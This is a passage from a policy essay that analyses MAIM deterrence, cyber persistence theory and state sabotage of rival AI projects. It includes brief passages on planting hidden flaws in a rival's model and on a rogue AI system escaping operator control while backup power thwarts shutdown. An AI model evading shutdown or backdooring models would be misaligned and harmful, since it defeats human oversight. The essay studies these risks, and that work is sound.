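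Adding punishment lowers the required s. If a state whose project fails also loses 100 from wider hostilities, the required s in the first example falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Much of the deterrence would then come from the top of the escalation ladder, where the steps are most likely to start a war.

Additional rivals can also make the threat of sabotage more effective. In a March 2025 TIME article, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect Russia to threaten American projects even though it has little chance of building superintelligence first. A state that cannot win has the least to lose by disrupting the race. If three rivals each have an independent 60 per cent chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94 per cent. But if each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about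 27 per cent.

### Deterrence or prevention?

The TIME article says that any destabilising AI project by a rival "will provoke retaliation". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAIM depends on preemption, not retaliation. Rivals would disrupt a project whenever they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

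The restatement is more consistent, but it moves the proposal away from deterrence. If a government cancels a project because it expects sabotage, the threat has deterred it, mostly by denial. If the government goes ahead and its rivals wreck the project, deterrence has failed, but the rivals may still get what they wanted, unlike a nuclear power that has to carry out its threat. Under MAIM, nuclear powers could therefore keep superintelligence from being built for years by repeatedly attacking one another, without deterring anyone.

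Iran is a precedent for that kind of prevention, since the United States was still attacking its nuclear facilities 15 years after Stuxnet came to light. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and no means of disabling the American arsenal. The case shows that states will sabotage a technology they fear, but it provides little evidence about whether two powers that can sabotage each other's technology will both hold back.

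In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the odds that the argument holds. He divides it into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

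These figures are one researcher's guesses. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States refuses to give way, which is how a wider war might begin. Delaney's 25 per cent counts only delays caused by attacks, so it leaves out the best outcome for MAIM's supporters, in which the threat works without any attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it refused all inspection and kept fortifying, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify those steps, but few peaceful options would remain if a state had already ignored sabotage and negotiation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence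 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals could not observe one another's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Another objection is that losing a project is too small a penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the dangers critics raise come from the race itself.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default situation for great powers, provided they recognise it. They do not think it will remain stable on its own, so they propose measures to keep a misunderstanding from turning into a war.

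They want states to declare their escalation ladders, so that a government whose data centre fails after a cyberattack does not mistake the attack for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja add a more specific red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which, unlike today's AI-assisted research, a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. They cite projections that such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

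Hendrycks and Khoja would leave the exact position of that line vague and let governments clarify it in talks. Their example is the American power grid, which no rival has brought down by cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely what would make it retaliate. This shows that vague threats and restraint can exist together, but rivals may never have wanted to attack the grid. Declaring an escalation ladder is also in tension with keeping sabotage anonymous. They hope that a government would infer from early attacks that it had crossed a line, but it will not do so if it blames a faulty cooling system or the wrong country.

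Another measure is to build large data centres in remote places, much as the superpowers kept missile silos away from big cities. An attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war.

Inspections would help states tell a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja think that no government will readily admit inspectors without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage could supply. The methods they mention include checks on where chips are located and AI-assisted inspections, which might confirm that a site was following the rules without exposing its secrets.

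These methods are not ready. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, expects that only a deadly AI accident would lead Washington and Beijing to agree on a halt. In Liron Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), he says the United States could not now verify with confidence that China had stopped. If he is right, governments would still have to rely largely on espionage when deciding whether to attack.

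Hendrycks and colleagues want AI rivals to reach understandings against fortifying their projects, because even a rumour that one was building an invulnerable data centre could alarm the others. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In their account, both superpowers recognised that advanced missile defences could upset the balance, and agreed to stay vulnerable to each other.

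The analogy works well for cost. By Kent's reckoning, missile defences were a losing investment, so a state lost little by giving them up. If underground data centres are as slow and expensive to build as Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, a state would also lose little by promising not to build them. The analogy is harder to apply to computer security. An interceptor missile is difficult to mistake for anything else, but the safeguards that keep out foreign saboteurs also keep out criminals and terrorists. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should avoid the highest level of security, so that rivals can see into a project and disable it without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, and a laboratory that leaves itself open to foreign agencies is easier for anyone to steal from.

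Joint off-switches would go further than limits on fortification by letting rivals halt a dangerous project without attacking it. But shutting down an AI system is hard even within one country. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. In two recent events, on-site backup generators or batteries kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A switch shared with Beijing would need new equipment in American data centres and new law to let anyone use it.

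China may also doubt that the arrangement is meant to be mutual. The TIME article describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and combines it with tighter controls on chip exports and a push for American competitiveness. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as an offer to freeze the race while the United States is ahead. Chip controls would also leave China with fewer data centres to lose, and so less to fear from American sabotage.

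### A temporary arrangement

Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold off a destabilising race to superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to deterrence based more firmly on verification. Delaney takes the hope to be that the United States and China will increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this shared slowdown as a main attraction of MAIM, because a state that sabotages its rival in an ordinary race has a strong incentive to speed up its own work.

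Whether those years would be worth the risk depends on judgements that have little to do with deterrence. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Someone who thinks researchers can make superintelligence safe only after a long pause might accept a high risk of escalation, but a person more afraid of nuclear winter would not.

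Delay may also weaken the standoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to improve surveillance, and think closer monitoring could make covert sabotage harder over time. States would then lose some of the mildest ways of enforcing MAIM during the years meant for building inspections to replace it.

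## The case for a continuing contest that nobody wins

Advocates of racing want to win the contest over AI, and supporters of MAIM want to stop anyone from winning it. In other rivalries, the two sides harm each other every day, keep some of what they take, and never settle the matter. States have competed this way in cyberspace for about three decades, and cyber persistence theory is an attempt to explain why. Of the three views, it comes closest to describing a dynamic equilibrium, because each side has to keep acting just to maintain its position.

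### Constant contact

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set out the theory in a 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*. Fischerkeller is a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Goldman is a strategist at US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. Harknett is a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati.

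Harknett (2023), in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, begins by comparing cyberspace with nuclear and conventional war. A state that cannot stop a nuclear attack has to persuade its enemy not to launch one, and it can do so because nobody doubts how terrible the retaliation would be. The costs of conventional war are easier to dispute. At Verdun in 1916, one day's slaughter did not dissuade commanders from attacking again the next, and only attrition ended the offensives. In cyberspace a state can defend itself, but only temporarily. Blocking an intrusion hardly reduces the attacker's ability to try again, so the defender can't wear the attacker down.

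The theorists trace this to the way networks connect. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) argue in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* that interconnection puts states in "constant contact", because an adversary can reach valuable targets at any time without crossing a border. On land, at sea and in the air, by contrast, borders keep states apart in peacetime and their forces meet only occasionally. Cyberspace also keeps changing as people install new software, which removes some flaws and introduces others. A state that waits for an attack before retaliating will therefore usually be late. It has to keep the initiative by finding flaws in its own systems before rivals exploit them and by exploiting flaws in theirs.

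A state's gain from this is usually a "cyber fait accompli", a limited gain that it keeps because the victim doesn't notice, or can't or won't respond. Chinese hackers copied data on the F-35 fighter, and North Korea stole money through SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. Neither operation relied on a threat. Deterrence by punishment works badly against this sort of theft, because the victim may not know about it, and the threats that would frighten a thief most are out of proportion to the theft.

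### Limits that nobody negotiated

The theory also has to explain why constant attacks have not led to war. Its explanation adapts an idea from Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, who noticed that two sides in a fight can both observe limits without discussing them, which he called an agreed battle. In *agreed competition*, the cyber version, the limit lies just below an operation whose effects equal those of an armed attack. Crossing it gives the victim grounds to claim self-defence under the United Nations Charter and reply with missiles. States have little reason to risk a war over secrets and money that they can go on collecting while staying below the limit.

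The word "agreed" is a little misleading, because the United States has never accepted Chinese theft or Russian interference in its elections. Fischerkeller and Harknett mean only that states already recognise the upper limit. States are still working out what is acceptable below that limit by acting and seeing how the other side responds.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, claim that this competition tends towards an equilibrium, which can break down only if there is a lasting shift of power. If two states each gain 10 points of power a year at the other's expense, neither gets ahead. If one gains 10 and the other only 7, the weaker state loses a net three points a year, or 30 over ten years. If it would rather fight than accept that loss, the competition is no longer stable. Fischerkeller and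 Harknett argue that persistent engagement prevents such a shift by stopping rivals' gains from accumulating.

The condition implies that every state should compete without pause except the most successful one, which should know when to ease off, and few governments would find that easy. According to the same paper, the structure of the competition encourages restraint only when one state has a sustained advantage, because pressing it further could give the loser a reason to escalate.

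### How it became American doctrine

In its 2018 vision statement, Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, the idea of operating against adversaries continuously instead of waiting to retaliate. The Pentagon's cyber strategy of the same year added "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023) give examples in *Letter to the Editor*. American teams went to Montenegro before the 2020 US election to improve American defences, and worked with Ukrainian operators to learn about Russian methods and protect American systems against them. In March 2022 the FBI dismantled a Russian network of hijacked computers that nobody had yet turned against American interests.

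Goldman led the team that wrote the 2018 vision, according to Lawfare's *Emily O. Goldman* page, and Harknett had been scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command. America's adoption of the theory is therefore not independent evidence that it is right.

Its current status is less clear. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) never uses the terms "persistent engagement" or "defend forward", but it keeps much of the practice. The administration wants to erode adversaries' capabilities and defeat them "before they breach our networks and systems". It also wants to impose heavier consequences for aggression, including outside cyberspace, which is closer to deterrence by punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) compares this part of the strategy with the "layered cyber deterrence" that a congressional commission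 proposed, and notes that the promised action plan did not appear with the strategy.

Cyber Command still describes itself as "persistently engaged". It is less clear how far the command has put this doctrine into practice, since *Dominating the Digital Space* (2025) still urged the United States to move from episodic operations to persistent campaigns. Persistent engagement seems to survive as a way of operating within a national strategy that also relies heavily on threats. Its theorists would object to that mixture, because they consider persistent engagement an alternative to deterrence below the level of armed conflict.

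### Does anything hold the balance in place?

*Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), by Jason Healey, who helped create the first American cyber command in 1998, and Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, accepts that disrupting adversaries may be useful but doubts that it produces stability. Healey and Snyder compare a stable system to a thermostat, which responds to a change in temperature by reversing it. Similarly, an empire can stabilise if each conquest farther from home costs more, until expansion is no longer profitable. A contest can also stabilise if a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attack. They find no similar stabilising mechanism in cyberspace.

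Healey and Snyder suspect that the apparent calm in cyberspace may just reflect the general state of relations between great powers, which have recently avoided attacking one another directly by any means. If those relations get worse, the restraint may end. Healey and Snyder point to the decades before the First World War, when, according to many observers, colonial competition let European powers work off their rivalry without fighting each other, until war broke out in 1914.

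They also doubt that states can learn limits by trading attacks. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod found that tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, won a tournament of strategies for a repeated game. But players in that game know which moves are hostile. Healey and Snyder cite the American intelligence finding that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he blamed Washington for the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. He may have been retaliating for things the United States had not done. Even if each side mistook only one in ten of the other's harmless acts for an attack, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of misreading at least one act in ten, and each mistaken reply could start another round of retaliation.

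Much depends on what the rivals want. Healey and Snyder distinguish a balanced competition, in which each side tries to do well without expecting to rule, from a competition for dominance, in which both may hold back for now but only because they hope to win later. They think American leaders have moved towards seeking dominance, and quote the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber as saying that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". That aim is also a problem for the theory of Fischerkeller and Harknett, who wrote in their 2018 paper that nobody can sustain dominance in cyberspace. A serious attempt at it could create the lasting imbalance they warned about. Lin (2021), in *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*, adds that Washington has yet to show that it would accept China pursuing its own goals in the same way.

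The results so far give the theory little support. Healey and Snyder see no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years, and say the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. This doesn't refute the theory, because nobody knows how much worse they would have been without persistent engagement. But because the theorists attribute instability to weak or absent persistent engagement, they can respond to almost any failure by recommending more of it. Healey asked in 2018 how long the approach would take to work and what would count as failure, and those still seem the right questions. Russia, Iran and North Korea gain a lot from hacking and risk little, and Perkovich (2022), in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, a generally admiring review of the book, finds no detailed reason in the book to think that the United States can change that.

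### What the theorists say in reply

Fischerkeller and Harknett answered earlier critics in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* (2019). They wrote that the absence of war "is not luck" and that states choose to compete short of war because they can make real gains that way and because American military strength deters them from going further. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect adversaries to cheat on tacit limits, as states do on treaties, and think constant engagement makes the cheating easier to anticipate.

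The two pairs of authors also disagree about what has worked. Healey and Snyder credit the Obama administration's political pressure with a steep fall in Chinese commercial espionage. Fischerkeller and Harknett had already written in their 2019 response to the earlier critics that the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi Jinping did not produce a sustained drop in the theft, and that Washington then turned to indictments. Both accounts could be true if the theft fell sharply and then rose again.

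The appeal to American military strength weakens the claim that the contest can do without deterrence. If fear of missiles and aircraft helps keep cyber operations below the limit, then the contest depends partly on deterrence. Anything that weakened that fear, including an AI lead that threatened a rival's ability to retaliate, could remove the limit.

In their 2023 letter, the theorists also caution that nobody has used cyber capabilities in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals, and that restraint in everyday competition does not show what would happen in one. Such a crisis would be the best test of whether the restraint comes from cyberspace itself or from fairly peaceful relations, since both explanations predict restraint in quiet years.

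Another explanation is that little has been at stake. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, sustained effects that theorists expected. States may tolerate a contest in which they lose files and money, but they might not tolerate one over AI if they thought they could lose everything.

### The same argument for AI

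Fischerkeller and Harknett limit agreed competition to cyberspace because they think only interconnection keeps states in constant contact. An AI contest that nobody wins would need something else to keep the rivals close, and the mechanism usually proposed is imitation.

An April 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage. A state with one atomic bomb was in a different position from a state with none, but AI models improve by degrees, and companies soon reproduce one another's advances. The essay says, without giving a source, that China's lag has shrunk from more than a year to two to three months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments it considers suggest China either already has models with advanced cyber skills or will have them in slightly less than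 a year.

A short lead in AI models is hard to use. The Cipher Brief essay says the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. If China matched a new model in three months, the lead would be gone long before American forces had the model in service.

The essay is less convincing as evidence that nobody wins. It argues that China is probably ahead in spreading AI through its economy, and notes that the country accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. That kind of advantage could grow for decades and leave one side much stronger, even without a single moment of victory. Fischerkeller and Harknett think this sort of slow shift in relative power could push a declining state into armed conflict.

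Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that governments cannot know what the next AI systems will do, how well they will work in war, or what a rival has already built or stolen. As an example of what a government can miss, he cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. He argues that because no government can be confident of winning, each has reason to prefer cooperation that makes both sides safer.

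Whether uncertainty makes a government cautious depends on what it expects from waiting. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought they might well lose but attacked anyway, because they thought holding back would be worse. A government that expected its rival to win the AI race might take a similar gamble. Each side's caution therefore depends partly on believing that the other is cautious too. Drexler proposes that rivals verify some of each other's capabilities without revealing everything, which might support that belief.

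### How fast is too fast

The AI version of the argument assumes that capability grows slowly compared with the time a rival needs to catch up. Let L be the follower's lag in months, and suppose that capability doubles every d months. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's. If a lead becomes decisive at some ratio R, the contest stays open as long as

L < d × log₂ R

Nobody knows the value of R, or how to measure military usefulness on such a simple scale. But suppose R is 8, which is three doublings. If capability doubles every 12 months, a rival can be almost three years behind and still be in the contest. If it doubles every three months, the limit is nine months, so China would still be in the contest at the lag the Cipher Brief gives, but not at the longest lag in CSIS's range. If it doubles every month, the limit is three months, and even the shorter lag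 is barely within it.

A fast AI research feedback loop would shrink d, and it could also lengthen L if the leader's models sped up its own research before the follower had anything comparable. Imitation might also get harder if companies kept their best models in-house for research instead of selling access to them. Rivals could then no longer study the outputs, and would have much less to copy unless they stole the models. Slow military procurement would offer some protection, though less against cyberattacks, which need no new factories or aircraft. Anthropic's finding that its research had not doubled in speed suggests that such a feedback loop has not started yet.

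Drexler accepts that automated research makes sudden leaps more likely and that one side could come to dominate. He thinks the greatest danger may come when the uncertainty ends, because a state that becomes sure it is losing could do something extreme. For example, it could set off a nuclear explosion high above its rival's coast, and the electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. The state might do this even if it were wrong about losing, perhaps because it had poor intelligence about what was happening inside its rival's laboratories.

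## Whether rivals can detect and stop each other's AI projects

The threat of sabotage under MAIM can deter a rival only if a government can tell that the rival's project is becoming dangerous, knows when to act, can do lasting damage, and will risk war to do it. Critics have challenged all four conditions.

### What a rival can see

Satellite images can show a large data centre, but it is much harder to tell how close the AI inside is to superintelligence. In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can count chips and data centres, but that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. An analyst who only counted chips would have underrated DeepSeek. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised them. The same analyst might overrate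 a government that was stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, to use Arnold's example.

False alarms add up because most large projects are harmless. Suppose a country has 20 large projects and only one is dangerous. Its rival's analysts have a 90 per cent chance of raising the alarm over the dangerous project and a 10 per cent chance of raising it over each harmless one. On average they raise 0.9 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about 32 per cent of their alarms are true. They also have an 86 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

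In the earlier example of a government choosing between a cyberattack and a missile strike, a 32 per cent chance of danger justified the cyberattack but not the missiles, which required more than 45 per cent. When better computer security made the cyberattack almost useless, the threshold for missiles fell to 25 per cent. The government would then launch the missiles after a single alarm, even though two in three alarms are false.

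The government could wait for a second source to confirm the first. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, about 81 per cent of alarms raised by both are true, but the government misses the dangerous project 19 per cent of the time instead of 10. Independence is also hard to achieve, because both sources may rely on the same count of chips or the rival may deceive them both. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, since a project that appears to be behind is less likely to attract sabotage.

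A sudden breakthrough might also leave a government no time to wait. Arnold worries about cases much faster than the months to years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, including Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within minutes, hours or days. A government that thinks such a leap is possible has a reason to attack before it is sure, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, though here the targets would be data centres rather than missiles.

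The United States and China can't monitor each other's AI projects equally well. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, and their security is weak. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the government, although many of them publish their models. Arnold concludes that American intelligence is at a serious disadvantage. If he is right, the United States is more likely than China to act on a false alarm or miss a real threat. More spying could make things worse, because an agent who can report on a laboratory's progress can often steal its research too.

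Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, not of MAIM in particular. They are partly right, because bad intelligence would frighten governments even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a frightened government is more likely to attack data centres if it has already prepared an escalation ladder for doing so, and may do nothing if it hasn't. Whether MAIM adds to the danger depends on whether governments would attack without it. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would still attack, and more chaotically.

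### A line that both sides can recognise

Good intelligence is of little use to a government that does not know what to look for. David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence. They include a threat that is clear, credible and severe enough to deter, a red line that a rival must cross to do the forbidden thing, and the deterring state's ability to monitor that line. Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness.

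Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could react, because a state might get from there to a decisive weapon before its rivals could respond. The line is also blurred. Each new model helps researchers a little more, so a state can approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A state could also reach it without aiming to. Training a model to program better will probably make it a better AI researcher too, and its developers can't predict by how much. They may improve it again after training by giving it new tools, and a foreign government knows even less about these gains than they do.

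The usual reply is that a vague line can still deter. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Moscow does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO government to shoot down a jet, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. This is a better example than the American power grid because Russia does test the limit. However, a pilot knows whose airspace the jet is in, while a laboratory might cross a line in AI research without knowing it, in which case no threat could have stopped it.

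Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Other governments could monitor either fairly easily and would have time to act. But enforcing such a line would also hold back much harmless and useful AI, which Hendrycks and Khoja want to allow.

China might also see no reason to draw a red line. Delaney starts from a 70 per cent chance that Beijing would expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. He notes in support that China has capable spies and that American companies probably cannot keep them out. But influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence might also describe an American project accurately but fail to foresee how it would change the balance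 of power.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports those doubts. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying and spreading AI matters as much as having the best model. A government with that outlook has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres. Delaney's 70 per cent therefore looks too high for China today, although he based it on an expectation that Chinese awareness would grow.

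Supporters of MAIM could try to hasten that, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that would suit them. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a danger in this. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) discusses a RAND study of preventive attacks, which states make to stop the balance of power from shifting against them. The study found such attacks most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. MAIM depends on leaders holding these same beliefs, since otherwise they would not bother to threaten sabotage.

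### How much time sabotage buys

Delaney counts Chinese sabotage as a success if it delays American AI by at least six months. A six-month delay would more than erase a three-month lead but would do little to close a two-year one.

The gentlest form of sabotage is to interfere with a model during training. Abecassis doubts that this would achieve much, because developers track a model's performance closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy. If they notice the damage after two weeks, they lose about two weeks' work. Delaney suggests that China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or simply claim to have planted one, and the US military might be afraid to use the model for anything important. This could take away much of the military value of an American lead without delaying the research.

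Malware can also break hardware. Stuxnet made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings, though MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. How much it delayed Iran is disputed. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical because Iran's uranium enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), called the evidence of damage inconclusive and thought the attack might even have benefited Iran in the end. Abecassis expects AI hardware to be harder to sabotage because it is spread across many sites and operators, who could switch off the power once they saw the malware spreading.

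A rival can't undo bomb damage by restoring a saved copy, but the long-term effect of bombing can be just as hard to judge. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used evidence that emerged from Iraq after 2003 to argue that the raid, long cited as proof that a preventive strike could work, had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower technical route to a bomb, but it also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

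Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by years if Iraq was already heading for one, but it may have brought a bomb closer if Iraq was not. No single estimate of the delay can settle this, because the answer depends on what Saddam would have done had Israel left the reactor alone. Similarly, a strike on commercial data centres could persuade a government to start the secret, all-out AI project that its rival had feared.

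How long a strike on data centres would delay AI depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Let f be the share of a country's compute that the attack destroys, and let h be the time in which better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result. If the country rebuilds nothing, algorithms make up for the loss after

delay = h × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Suppose h is 12 months. Destroying 11 per cent of the compute, to borrow the Stuxnet figure, delays the project by two months. Destroying half delays it by a year, and destroying seven-eighths delays it by three years. If AI speeds up the research until h is four months, destroying seven-eighths delays it by only one year. Rebuilding would shorten these delays, but researchers with fewer chips would probably also improve their algorithms more slowly, which would lengthen them.

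An attacker who wanted to delay a rival by years would therefore have to keep it from replacing its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the fragile supply chain, which is probably the strongest argument that sabotage could have a lasting effect. But exploiting it means attacking or blockading an industry that much of the world economy depends on.

Dispersal makes the attacker's job harder still. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. Delaney lists as a counterargument that compute is still very centralised, so for now an attacker could do a lot of damage by hitting relatively few places. Many smaller sites would be less efficient, but a government that expected an attack might accept the loss.

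A trained model is a file, so bombing the data centre where it was trained does not destroy it if its owners have a copy elsewhere, although they still need chips to run it. Sabotage therefore works much better before a dangerous model exists than afterwards, which puts more pressure on governments to act early, when their evidence is weakest.

Because models are easy to copy, the weaker side could also steal one instead of sabotaging its rival. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model and so remain competitive even if its own companies fell behind. One commenter on their essay counts theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. It may be the form least likely to start a war. But China has less compute, so it could not do as much with the same model. If the United States had five times as many chips, it could run five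 copies for each one that China ran.

Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, teams playing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides down, but he never saw it stop either of them. As he says, the exercises are a small sample, and players know that nobody will die. The results look more like the continuing contest in cyberspace than like deterrence.

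### Would one nuclear power strike another's data centres?

Missiles could do more damage than malware, but only if a government were willing to fire them. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argued in an earlier essay with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that the threat is not credible. They wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also feared that each side would watch the other so nervously that it would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". These objections are in tension, since a threat nobody believes should not make anyone nervous. Both could still apply if leaders usually doubted the threat but panicked in a crisis.

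The victim can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as saying that the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that MAIM relies on preemption does not answer this objection, because a state that attacks preemptively still has to fear retaliation from its victim.

A small risk of nuclear war is enough to change the decision to strike. In the earlier example, a rival's dominance would be a loss of 1,000 for a government, and a missile strike had an 80 per cent chance of preventing it. Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 10,000, and the alternative to firing is doing nothing. A government that was certain of the danger should fire only if it put the chance of nuclear war below 8 per cent. If it had only a single alarm, of the kind that is true 32 per cent of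 the time, the chance would have to be below about 2.6 per cent. No government can estimate such a risk that precisely. A leader who believed that losing to an American or Chinese superintelligence was as bad as nuclear war would accept far more risk, which is another reason why beliefs about AI matter.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the first version of the study that Clark discusses, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They say the danger depends on four things: how far leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. MAIM's supporters have good arguments about the expected shift in power. Their case is weakest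 on the attacker's losses, at least between nuclear powers.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a war is more likely to start because a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than because its rival wants to prevent one. This counts against MAIM, which relies on the follower to restrain the leader. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI may have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation. Sabotage by the leader would then help make its dominance permanent.

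Strategists now openly debate striking first, at least in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by former White House official Jacob Stokes for the think tank Center for a New American Security, considers what the United States might do if China were about to develop AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as suggesting that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option. A think tank's list of options is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it shows that strategists no longer regard such strikes as unthinkable.

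The Chinese reaction was angry. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in a state-run newspaper, stressed that both countries are nuclear powers and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also warned that governments could next label any country's chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. A state newspaper would be unlikely to admit that China was intimidated, so the editorial is weak evidence of whether such threats would work. But it does suggest that China would not see a strike on its data centres as a limited act of self-defence, as MAIM's supporters hope rivals would.

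In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks knocked some American military systems offline, according to TechRadar. But Iran was already at war, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet bombed a data centre inside a nuclear-armed state to stop an AI project.

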